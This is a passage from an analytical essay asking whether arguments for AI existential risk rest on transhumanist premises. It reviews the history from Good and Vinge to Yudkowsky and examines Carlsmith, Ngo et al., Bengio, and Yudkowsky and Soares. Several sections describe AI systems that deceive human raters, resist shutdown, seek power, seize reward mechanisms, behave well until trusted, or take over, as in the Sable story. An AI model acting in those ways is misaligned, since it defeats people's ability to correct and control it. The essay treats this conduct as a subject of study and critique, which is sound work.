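None of these men belonged to a transhumanist organisation, but this is limited evidence that they were free of transhumanist influence, because the ideas are older than the organisations. Bostrom's history describes *Daedalus*, a 1923 essay in which the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane looked forward to genetics making people taller, healthier and cleverer, and J. D. Bernal's 1929 speculations about bionic implants and space colonies. *Daedalus* was a bestseller, so Turing and Good could easily have come across such ideas when they were young, though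 Turing cited Butler. Wiener drew on old tales, including that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Bostrom treats that story as a variation on the legend of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish mysticism, which gives step 2 some religious ancestry, although Wiener's evidence was the draughts program.

Good is the hardest of the four to separate from transhumanism, since he hoped that a superior machine would save humanity. But according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

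### The Extropians and Bostrom

Organised transhumanism in its present form began in California. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", which don't suggest opposition to a technology. Bostrom thinks the institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences, and that many people first met transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s.

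Vernor Vinge was the link between Good and this group. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said that machines with greater than human intelligence would cause it. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results.

In September 1998 the Extropians spent two weeks debating Vinge's idea. The economist Robin Hanson kept a selection of the posts in *Singularity*, which opens with Finney (1998). Vinge himself took part and distinguished three possible outcomes, which were no singularity, a "hard takeoff" in which superhuman intelligence arrives and transforms everything very quickly, and a "soft" takeoff that takes longer. He considered a very hard takeoff the most likely. He ranked no singularity second, because programmers might never learn to manage sufficiently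 complex software.

Hanson was unconvinced about the speed. He argued that if faster processors meant faster progress, growth should have been steady over the hundred thousand years in which human brains ran at the same speed, but it had risen enormously. Computers had also become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not defend them. So the people who gave the fast takeoff its name had not agreed on an argument for it.

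The programmer Hal Finney disputed the claim, common among Vinge's followers, that people can no more understand a superintelligence than an insect can understand people. He pointed out that a butterfly does predict people in the one respect that matters to it, by treating them as large animals and keeping away. People might likewise predict a few simple things about a far superior mind. The warning about AI depends on this being possible, because step 3 predicts that the machine will avoid shutdown. If nothing could be known about what lies beyond the singularity, nobody would have grounds for that prediction.

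Bostrom took part in the debate. Earlier that year, he and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association. He recalls that they wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. In 2002 he published "Existential Risks" in a journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The paper gave the field its name and defined existential risk to cover extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Three of its four categories of disaster are about posthumanity: people never attain it, they attain a poor version of it, or a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything worth having.

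The fourth category is sudden extinction, where Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence along with nuclear war and asteroids. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its only goal is to find the answer, and it takes the matter because more computing power helps. The example includes all five steps, though the third appears only as an illustration. The paper is good evidence for the critics, since a leading transhumanist published it in a transhumanist journal and used transhumanist values to sort the disasters. But the machine in his example would kill people whether or not they wanted to become posthuman.

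### Yudkowsky's plan to build it first

Eliezer Yudkowsky took longer to reach the warning and left a much fuller record of how he did. In *Sites* (1996), a post to the Extropians' list, the 17-year-old Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" and summed up its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later started a mailing list for people who shared this aim. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), named the Extropians' list as the new list's parent. The new list was for practical work and excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a future was desirable in principle.

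In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity might bring "the true Utopia", with endless life and growth for every human being, and that he wanted his four living grandparents to see it. Critics are right that this has a religious element, and one of the principles is called Apotheosis, which means becoming a god. But Yudkowsky also insisted that the singularity was a natural event which people would bring about by pressing buttons. He wrote that anyone who identified it with the apocalypse of a particular religion was welcome to help, as long as they kept quiet about that belief.

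The *Principles*, as revised in April 2001, also consider the possibility that superintelligent machines have no reason to be fond of people and break them up for spare atoms. Yudkowsky's reaction is startling given his later career. He wrote that perhaps the machines would then be right, and people who understood the issues as well as the machines did would agree. Even if he knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he thought creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share, because dying to make something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. He already accepted steps 1 and 4, at least as possibilities, but his devotion to intelligence led him to doubt step 5.

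At this time, Yudkowsky feared extinction from nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and could serve as weapons. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, published in full on 1 January 2000), he wrote that such weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought a superintelligence was the best hope of preventing this, so he planned to build a "seed AI", a program that could repeatedly redesign itself until it surpassed people, before anyone perfected the weapons. He expected public hostility and wanted his allies to resist any attempt to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if governments passed them.

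Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Its mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The best-known organisation warning about AI risk therefore began by trying to build self-improving AI, which it now warns against. It also had close ties to the transhumanist movement, and sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005.

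### The argument that changed his mind

Yudkowsky's early confidence rested on an argument that he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It begins with the question of whether life has a meaning. Suppose the probability that it does is *p*, and that a superintelligence which discovered the meaning and acted on it would achieve something of value *V*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of building the machine is then

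*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V*,

so the possibility that life is meaningless drops out of the sum, however likely it is. People have argued about the meaning of life for millennia without settling it, so they should build something clever enough to settle it for them. And if someone objects that the machine might kill everyone, there are two cases. Either killing everyone is the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case there is nothing wrong with building the machine.

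The formula's arithmetic is correct, but the argument also assumes that any sufficiently intelligent mind that worked out what is right would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky says he hadn't noticed this premise. He wrote in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he had believed a superintelligence would do right automatically. Without that premise, there is a third case, in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

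He gave this account years later, admitting that he was working from memory and could not bear to reread his old texts. The *Principles* support his account on the main point. They mention a time when he was sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and still call that idea "probably true".

His view shifted in two stages. By 2001 he had decided that engineers should design an AI to be friendly instead of trusting it to become so, and he wrote a book-length document on how to do this, *Creating Friendly AI*. But he still thought of such design as a precaution. The second stage began, by his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), when he was working on a science fiction story and invented a device that does no thinking but forces a particular outcome to occur. He already had two other examples of processes that steer events towards particular results, natural selection and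 human intelligence, and the third led him to ask what they had in common. He concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

Described in this way, an AI consists of a model that links actions to outcomes and a rule that scores the outcomes. The model doesn't determine the rule, so a better model only makes the AI better at reaching whatever the rule scores highly. Such an AI could fill the universe with paperclips and never encounter a reason to stop. Yudkowsky then reexamined the AI he had designed in 1997. As far as he could make sense of it, it would have killed everyone and converted everything within reach into tools useful for any goal, such as stored energy and computers. It would have had no goal to use them for and no programs to run on the computers.

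In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky says he realised in late 2002 that he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to build a safe AI. He asks why he had not said "Stop" a year earlier, when he had already noticed the problem. He suggests that he was afraid of losing status, and perhaps also reluctant to slow down on the way to a singularity that seemed "so right and so necessary". If that reluctance played a part, his transhumanism helped delay the warning.

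After stopping, Yudkowsky still meant to solve the problem of making AI friendly. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented under the essay that solving it would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would not become easier because rivals were in a hurry. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him describing the mission as "just go do it", since civilisation wasn't handling the matter on its own. That year the institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its new mission statement still allowed it to build a superintelligence itself if necessary. He called for everyone to stop only later, most prominently in the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025.

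He also kept much of the earlier vision. In December 2002 he offered his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who would fund the research with $100 million a year. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written for Hanson in 2008, he imagined a good superintelligence that would give the world better rules, fade into the background and vanish when nobody needed it. He added that if this was a god ruling over people, then so was the present arrangement, in which people age and die, and that god was malevolent. He eventually dropped the word "Singularity", however, which he says on his website had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He referred readers to Good's intelligence explosion instead.

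### The dates that failed

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky forecast when several technologies would arrive at the then-current rate of progress, assuming for each that none of the others had arrived first. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted the engineer Eric Drexler as expecting it in 2015. Yudkowsky gave it a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, but added that recent breakthroughs might have moved the even-odds date to "2010, or earlier". He expected AI in 2020 and adults re-engineered for greater rationality in 2015.

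None of these events happened by the predicted date. The nanotechnology forecast is the worst failure, because he gave it a 95 percent chance within an 18-year window, and Drexler's atom-by-atom factories still don't exist. Missing an even-odds date may only be bad luck, but a 95 percent forecast should fail only one time in twenty. The AI forecast has held up better, though no program in 2020 could redesign itself into a superintelligence.

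The *Plan* also sets a deadline of 2005 to 2010 for completing the superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, though Yudkowsky says there that this is "not the most likely date". The deadline follows from the bad forecast, so it should not be counted as a second failed forecast.

Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. That is reasonable for his philosophy, but less so for his record as a forecaster. At 20 he was nearly certain that a technology capable of killing everyone would arrive within two decades, and he was wrong. His claim that the weapons would then destroy the world remains untested, since nobody has built them. The failed forecast is a good reason to discount his dates for AI, and some reason to discount his confidence in general. It doesn't refute any of the five steps, because they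 contain no dates.

### How far the dependence goes

The transhumanist period added four main ideas to the work of Turing, Wiener and Good. The first is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which has transhumanist values built into it. The second is the fast takeoff, which got its name on the Extropians' mailing list. Good had already described the feedback loop, and in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out how machines that design faster machines could reach a limit within a few years. The third is orthogonality, the thesis that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the fourth is instrumental convergence, which is step 3. Bostrom named both in 2012.

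The orthogonality thesis extends Wiener's point from a machine that plays war games to one smarter than its makers. People don't seem to need to be transhumanists to accept it. When Yudkowsky presented it to the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts the warnings about AI, Caplan (2016) found most of the wording "jargony" but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Step 3 has the closest ties to the movement. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave it a general form in 2008, a year after speaking at the Singularity Institute's annual summit. An older version has similar connections. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the example of a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to prove a mathematical theorem. Minsky was a scientific adviser to Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive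 them.

Step 3 and the combination of the five steps into one argument are therefore historically dependent, but the other steps individually are not. The critics are right about the authors, but Yudkowsky's case makes it hard to explain the conclusion by their hopes. He wanted immortality and enhanced minds both before and after 2002, but around that year he went from racing to build a superintelligence to saying that nobody knew how to build a safe one. He gave up the belief that a superior mind would be good by nature, which is the most religious-looking premise in his early work.

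His confidence that superintelligence was coming and would be overwhelmingly powerful, by contrast, dated from his teens, when he took up the idea after reading a foreword by Vinge. This was long before there were AI systems that could have given him much evidence for it, and he did not revise it when he rethought his views in 2002. If his background distorted his judgement, it most likely did so at steps 1 and 4.

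## Technical restatements and their premises

Yudkowsky's early writings are openly transhumanist. Later writers have put the warning in the language of machine learning and risk assessment, and someone could read hundreds of pages of their work without coming across posthumans. The argument may no longer need those earlier beliefs, or these writers may only have learned not to mention them. To find out, one has to list each text's premises and check whether any would be accepted only by a transhumanist, a longtermist or a religious believer.

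### Two older versions

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it important partly as proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". Russell criticises the usual way of designing AI, in which engineers write down an objective and build a machine to maximise it. He argues that nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a more capable machine will sacrifice the missing part more thoroughly. The machine will also have a reason to stop people from changing its objective, because a change would keep it from achieving the current one.

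The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) reposts a newspaper article in which Russell distinguished this problem from the Hollywood robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI*, which draws on an interview with him, attributes more of the problem to machines' poor understanding of the world. If poor understanding were the only problem, better AI would solve it, but a badly chosen objective becomes more dangerous as AI improves.

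These premises are all about engineering, but Russell's remedy includes a value judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the remedy's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that this uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Some transhumanists would reject the first principle because it gives no weight to what an AI might want for itself.

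In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann complained that most earlier writers had argued in abstract terms borrowed from older kinds of AI. They asked whether the case for existential risk held for deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on data. They assumed that developers would first train a network to predict text and other data, then adjust it using people's ratings of its behaviour.

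Their argument has three parts. The first is that training on human ratings rewards whatever looks good to the raters. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. A system with more information about its situation could use such tricks only when nobody would notice.

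The second part is that networks can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterward. In a toy game, a program earned rewards for opening boxes with keys, and keys were scarce. When researchers made keys plentiful, it collected far more than it could use. The third part is that a system with long-range goals would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The paper quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Such a system would also benefit from behaving well until its makers trusted it.

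The most disputable premise is that AI systems will come to plan towards long-range goals. Ngo and his co-authors expected this because planning is useful and developers would design for it, but they admitted that many of their concepts "remain abstract and informal". Someone can accept or reject that prediction without any opinion about posthumans. The paper takes instrumental convergence from Bostrom and cites him again when it calls loss of control an existential threat. These citations show a historical dependence on the older literature, but the argument would be the same without them.

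### Carlsmith's six factors

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most explicit version. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, and put a probability on each of six claims about the world by 2070. Each estimate assumes the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Estimate | Main grounds | Does rejecting transhumanism change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
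| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at some work that confers power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | A forecast of AI progress | Only for someone who took the forecast from belief in a singularity |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks that people want done | Not if the incentives are commercial or military |
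| 3. Avoiding systems that would seek power is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers select for behaviour and don't directly control objectives | It removes one reason for optimism |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Competition, and some careless developers | No |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | Damage on that scale would mean that earlier safeguards had failed | Perhaps, for someone in awe of intelligence |
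| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement of value | Hardly, and if so upwards |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith's 65 percent for feasibility draws on investigations at his own employer, along with expert and personal opinion. A sceptic could fairly discount that figure, and lowering it to 30 percent reduces his overall estimate to 2.4 percent. But a reader in 2026 can judge feasibility from several more years of AI progress instead of relying on what one funder expected in 2021.

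The 80 percent estimate for incentives depends partly on whether other people hold transhumanist beliefs. If Gebru and Torres are right that companies pursue AGI out of devotion to a posthuman future, those companies have a motive besides profit, and a critic who accepts the TESCREAL thesis should raise the estimate. The estimate for the difficulty of alignment should also rise for anyone who gives up the young Yudkowsky's belief that a superior mind would be good by nature, since they have one less reason to expect things to go well.

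A transhumanist bias would most likely appear in the 40 percent estimate for total disempowerment. Carlsmith opens with what he calls a backdrop picture, in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world. His examples are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a large copper mine, none of which another species could have built. He grants that the usual comparison between humans and chimpanzees is far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A reader who suspects that reverence for intelligence has inflated the 40 percent estimate might halve it, which would reduce the total risk to 2.6 percent. Halving the feasibility estimate as well would reduce it to 1.3 percent.

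The last factor is the only value premise, and its wording is longtermist. Following Toby Ord, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, but he invites readers to substitute their own definition. Without this factor, his estimates give a 5.4 percent chance that nearly everyone permanently loses power, so including the longtermist premise slightly lowers his total. People who expect AI to make a better future than humans would are those with most reason to lower his 95 percent estimate for this factor.

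In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the six claims. Raising feasibility to 100 percent and keeping his other old figures would give only about 8 percent, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one other claim too.

Carlsmith acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind, and his high and low guesses for the factors gave anything from 1 to 40 percent. He also says that he mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues who are "heavily selected for being concerned", and that he could correct for this only hazily. That selection is an irrelevant influence of the kind Vavova describes. The critics' institutional point is therefore a reason to distrust the size of his estimates, but it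 doesn't add a transhumanist premise to his argument.

### The official version and Bengio's own

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Nations, nominated advisers. The advisers gave only technical feedback, so their being named doesn't mean they endorsed the report, but at least one would probably have objected if it had relied on transhumanist beliefs.

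The chapter on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. These scenarios require systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. The chapter defines the relevant capabilities, such as deception, by what systems do, without assuming anything about consciousness. It sets aside the slower process that Sadin fears, in which people come to rely on AI for their decisions.

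The authors report that some experts find extinction plausible and others think such outcomes implausible, but don't themselves argue that the danger is probable. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about AI's capabilities, behaviour and use. In February 2026 they judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control, although the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents can now finish much longer tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, has a similar definition and adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

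The chapter's history of the idea credits Turing, Good and Wiener with raising the concern but omits the transhumanists who joined the steps into one argument. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more serious criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which is that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible.

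They also mention the objection that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. Someone might agree because they believe that God directs history, or for a secular reason, such as having watched a financial crisis. But the official chapter assumes only that people can currently correct their machines or turn them off, and that losing this ability would be bad. It doesn't assume that humanity is steering the future.

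Bengio himself argued for the warning in an earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which traces the risk to two common ways of training AI. A system trained to maximise rewards would do best by seizing the reward mechanism, if it could, and making sure nobody ever took it back. A system trained to imitate people might pick up their desire to survive and their ability to deceive. Negotiating with such systems would not help for long, because bargains tend to last only while neither side is sure of winning a fight.

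The paper then appeals to the precautionary principle, which it says has guided policy on dangerous biological research and on geoengineering. Under this principle, people should carefully evaluate a risk before taking it if the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. This is a value premise, but hardly a transhumanist one, and it fits poorly with the "boundless expansion" of Max More's Extropian principles. The paper treats people who want superintelligence to replace humanity as a danger, since they might release a self-preserving AI on purpose.

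The appeal to precaution is also the weakest part of the case, because almost any frightening story describes an extreme harm of unknown likelihood. If the true probability were one in a billion, the argument would work only for longtermists. The paper avoids this problem by arguing that the probability is not negligible, citing surveys of researchers and its own account of training. Nor does it oppose superintelligence in principle. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and that could, among other uses, help build superintelligence more safely.

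### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the hardest case because its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are transhumanists. Kraus (2025) reconstructs their argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the site Lawfare.

Proponents of the technical argument expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually, since companies are trying to and nothing in physics forbids it. Engineers don't write such systems line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, as a chess program pursues a win, but they may not be the goals its makers intended. Evolution similarly favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with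 strange goals would have little use for people, who could no more fight it than a cavalry regiment from 1825 could fight a modern army.

None of these steps requires anyone to want immortality or a posthuman future. The value premise is that it would be bad if everyone died. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book argues at some length against people who would welcome replacement by superior machines.

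Yudkowsky's hopes have included endless life and reaching the stars, yet in their book he and Soares call for an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Collier reports in *More Was Possible* that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Someone who wanted only to reach the posthuman future quickly would not ask for these restrictions.

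The old outlook is easier to see in the book's examples. In its story of a takeover, an AI named Sable invents microscopic factories that rearrange atoms and copy themselves. These closely resemble the machines that Yudkowsky once gave a 95 percent chance of arriving by 2020. The book presents the story as one of many possibilities, and Sable starts a pandemic before it invents the factories, so the argument doesn't depend on them. But a reader who finds step 4 convincing mainly because of molecular factories should become less confident in it.

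One of the three gaps Kraus finds is the difficulty of alignment, which the book supports with analogies to space probes, nuclear reactors, computer security and evolution. Nobody supervised evolution, but engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes, and they might also get help from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system that is useful "while being aligned enough to consistently avoid murdering people".

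Another gap in the argument is whether a misaligned AI would win against humanity. Companies could guard their systems better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI models could monitor the powerful ones for signs of malice. A superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI agents, though Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AIs could side with one another against people.

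The last gap is in the account of what happens before extinction. Kraus calls it seriously implausible that, in the Sable story, the developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. The book also assumes a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone, but doesn't clearly explain why there should be one.

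These gaps roughly match Carlsmith's estimates for alignment, disempowerment and large-scale damage, and they show how much the two cases differ. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Six factors would have to average about 99.9 percent each to multiply to 99.5 percent. Yudkowsky has objected that breaking a claim into many stages can mislead, and Carlsmith concedes that people's reluctance to give very high probabilities lowers the product when there are many stages. But when Carlsmith regrouped his case into three premises, he still got about 5 percent. Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky's confidence is premature and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

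Collier, who shares the worry about superintelligence, thinks the book's near-certainty depends on a fast takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and doesn't defend. Without a sudden jump in AI ability, people would have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

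She also points out that the book presents opaque training as evidence that AI will have alien goals, but Yudkowsky had reached that conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change abruptly as it improved itself. It can be reasonable to keep a conclusion after losing one reason for it if others support it. But he would probably still believe this one if the argument from opaque training had turned out false, so that argument doesn't explain his confidence. His belief in a fast takeoff might, and he held that belief before there was much evidence for it.

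### What the texts would have to be hiding

A text relies on a hidden premise only if its stated premises fall short of its conclusion and the hidden premise fills the gap. Transhumanist values don't fill such a gap in any of the six texts. A duty to create posthumans, or a promise of salvation, would not make an AI more likely to deceive its makers or escape their control.

The step from intelligence to power is a better candidate. Ngo and colleagues consider it too dangerous to deploy power-seeking AI even when nobody can say how it would take over, because they expect highly intelligent agents to be very good at getting what they want. Transhumanists may find this especially easy to believe, but others believe it too, including The Argument's reviewer, who draws on experience as a parent. Five-year-olds who plot against adults fail because they don't know what will give them away, and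 the reviewer expects people to do no better against a superintelligence. The comparison is limited because parents also have advantages other than intelligence, such as control of the house and car. Everyday experience shows that intelligence helps in a contest, but not that it would be enough to defeat everyone on Earth.

The table lists what each text needs and the assumption that a critic would have to find concealed in it.

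| Text | Main factual premises | Value premise | Would only a transhumanist, longtermist or believer accept any of it? | Possible hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019 | Written objectives leave things out, and capable machines pursue them anyway | Machines should serve human preferences | No | Greater intelligence brings enough power to resist correction |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Useful planning systems are feasible, hard to align and able to take power | Involuntary disempowerment is a catastrophe | Only the definition of catastrophe, which readers may replace | None at this point: he states the link between intelligence and power openly |
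| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | Ratings reward deception, and networks learn unintended long-range goals | Losing control to AI is unacceptable | No | Intelligence brings power even by routes nobody can name |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Current training methods can produce self-preserving agents | Precaution about extreme harms | No | Longtermism, but only if the probability is tiny |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Training gives AI strange goals, and superintelligence would win | It is bad if everyone dies | No | A fast takeoff |
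| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Loss of control requires capability, tendency and opportunity | Human control is worth keeping | No | People have control now |

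## Whether the argument needs a singularity or a theory of mind

Critics who look for an article of faith in the AI warning usually find it in step 1, the claim that people can build AI that outperforms humans at the work that confers power, or in the speed of the takeover in step 4. They often treat three different beliefs as one: that machines can match human performance, that minds are computations, so that a computer could be conscious or run a copy of someone's mind, and that progress in AI will end in a singularity. Someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious, and that technology will never change faster than people can follow, can still expect a machine to plan a war better than any general.

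### Performance without minds

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that Bostrom's case for superintelligence rests on "computationalist premises". Computationalism is the theory that the mind is a computer and thinking is computation. Grba points to scientists who regard intelligence and consciousness as evolved biological phenomena. Since nobody knows whether a computer can emulate human intelligence, Grba concludes that superintelligence "remains a mere assumption".

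Machines can outperform people without copying how people think, which weakens this objection. Chess programs beat every grandmaster by searching millions of positions, which no grandmaster does. Step 1 is about results, so a critic would have to show that computation alone can't produce some of them.

Computationalism makes step 1 easier to believe. If the brain is a computer, a big enough machine could run the same computation, so human-level AI must be possible in principle. The philosopher David Chalmers used an argument of this kind in his 2010 paper on the singularity. He also gave an argument that doesn't require copying the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

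Chalmers kept consciousness out of this part of the paper, arguing that systems that behaved like superintelligences would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He later asked separately whether a person copied into a computer would be conscious and would still be the same person. That discussion, also published on its own as *Mind Uploading* (2014), suggests that people who want to keep up with machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. This idea is plainly transhumanist, but it concerns what people might do once such machines exist. Belief in machine consciousness may even weaken the warning at step 5, since someone who thinks AIs could have good lives may mind less if they take over.

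When Chalmers wrote, anyone who accepted step 1 had to rely heavily on general arguments like his. There is now more evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is valid whether or not Claude has a mind, and people can check it without holding any opinion about the singularity.

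AI progress since the 1990s matters to the charge that belief in superintelligence rests on faith. Yudkowsky was sure in the 1990s that superintelligence was coming, when he had almost no AI systems to cite as evidence. Someone who reaches a similar view today can cite machines that have done what the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. If they stopped believing in a singularity, their confidence in step 1 need not fall much.

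But the proof doesn't establish all of step 1. Alpöge says a person guided the approach until near the end. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether each attempt is right, and nobody has a similar check for diplomacy or military planning. A reasonable person can dispute the extrapolation from mathematics to those fields, but it is based on evidence.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

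The main theoretical support for the singularity is the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. Chalmers broke the idea down into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people; if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person; and if there is, it will soon lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban.

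The last premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers could then design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts the loop in terms of labour. AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce, and this workforce produces better systems, which add to it again. But researchers may duplicate each other's work, and new ideas tend to get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. Economists have a simple model for weighing these effects, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies to AI:

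growth rate of *A* = *I*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *I* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If AI does all the research, *I* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ − β). Each doubling of quality then takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

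Small differences add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold improvement | Millionfold | Trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less | 6.5 years | 8.8 years | 9.9 years |
| The same | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 10 percent more | 16 years | 57 years | 443 years |

Setting λ = 0.6 and β = 0.45 gives roughly the top row, and raising β to 0.74 gives the bottom one. In the top row, the total time stays below ten years however many doublings there are, so on paper the software becomes infinitely good at the ten-year mark. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Real software would hit some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then.

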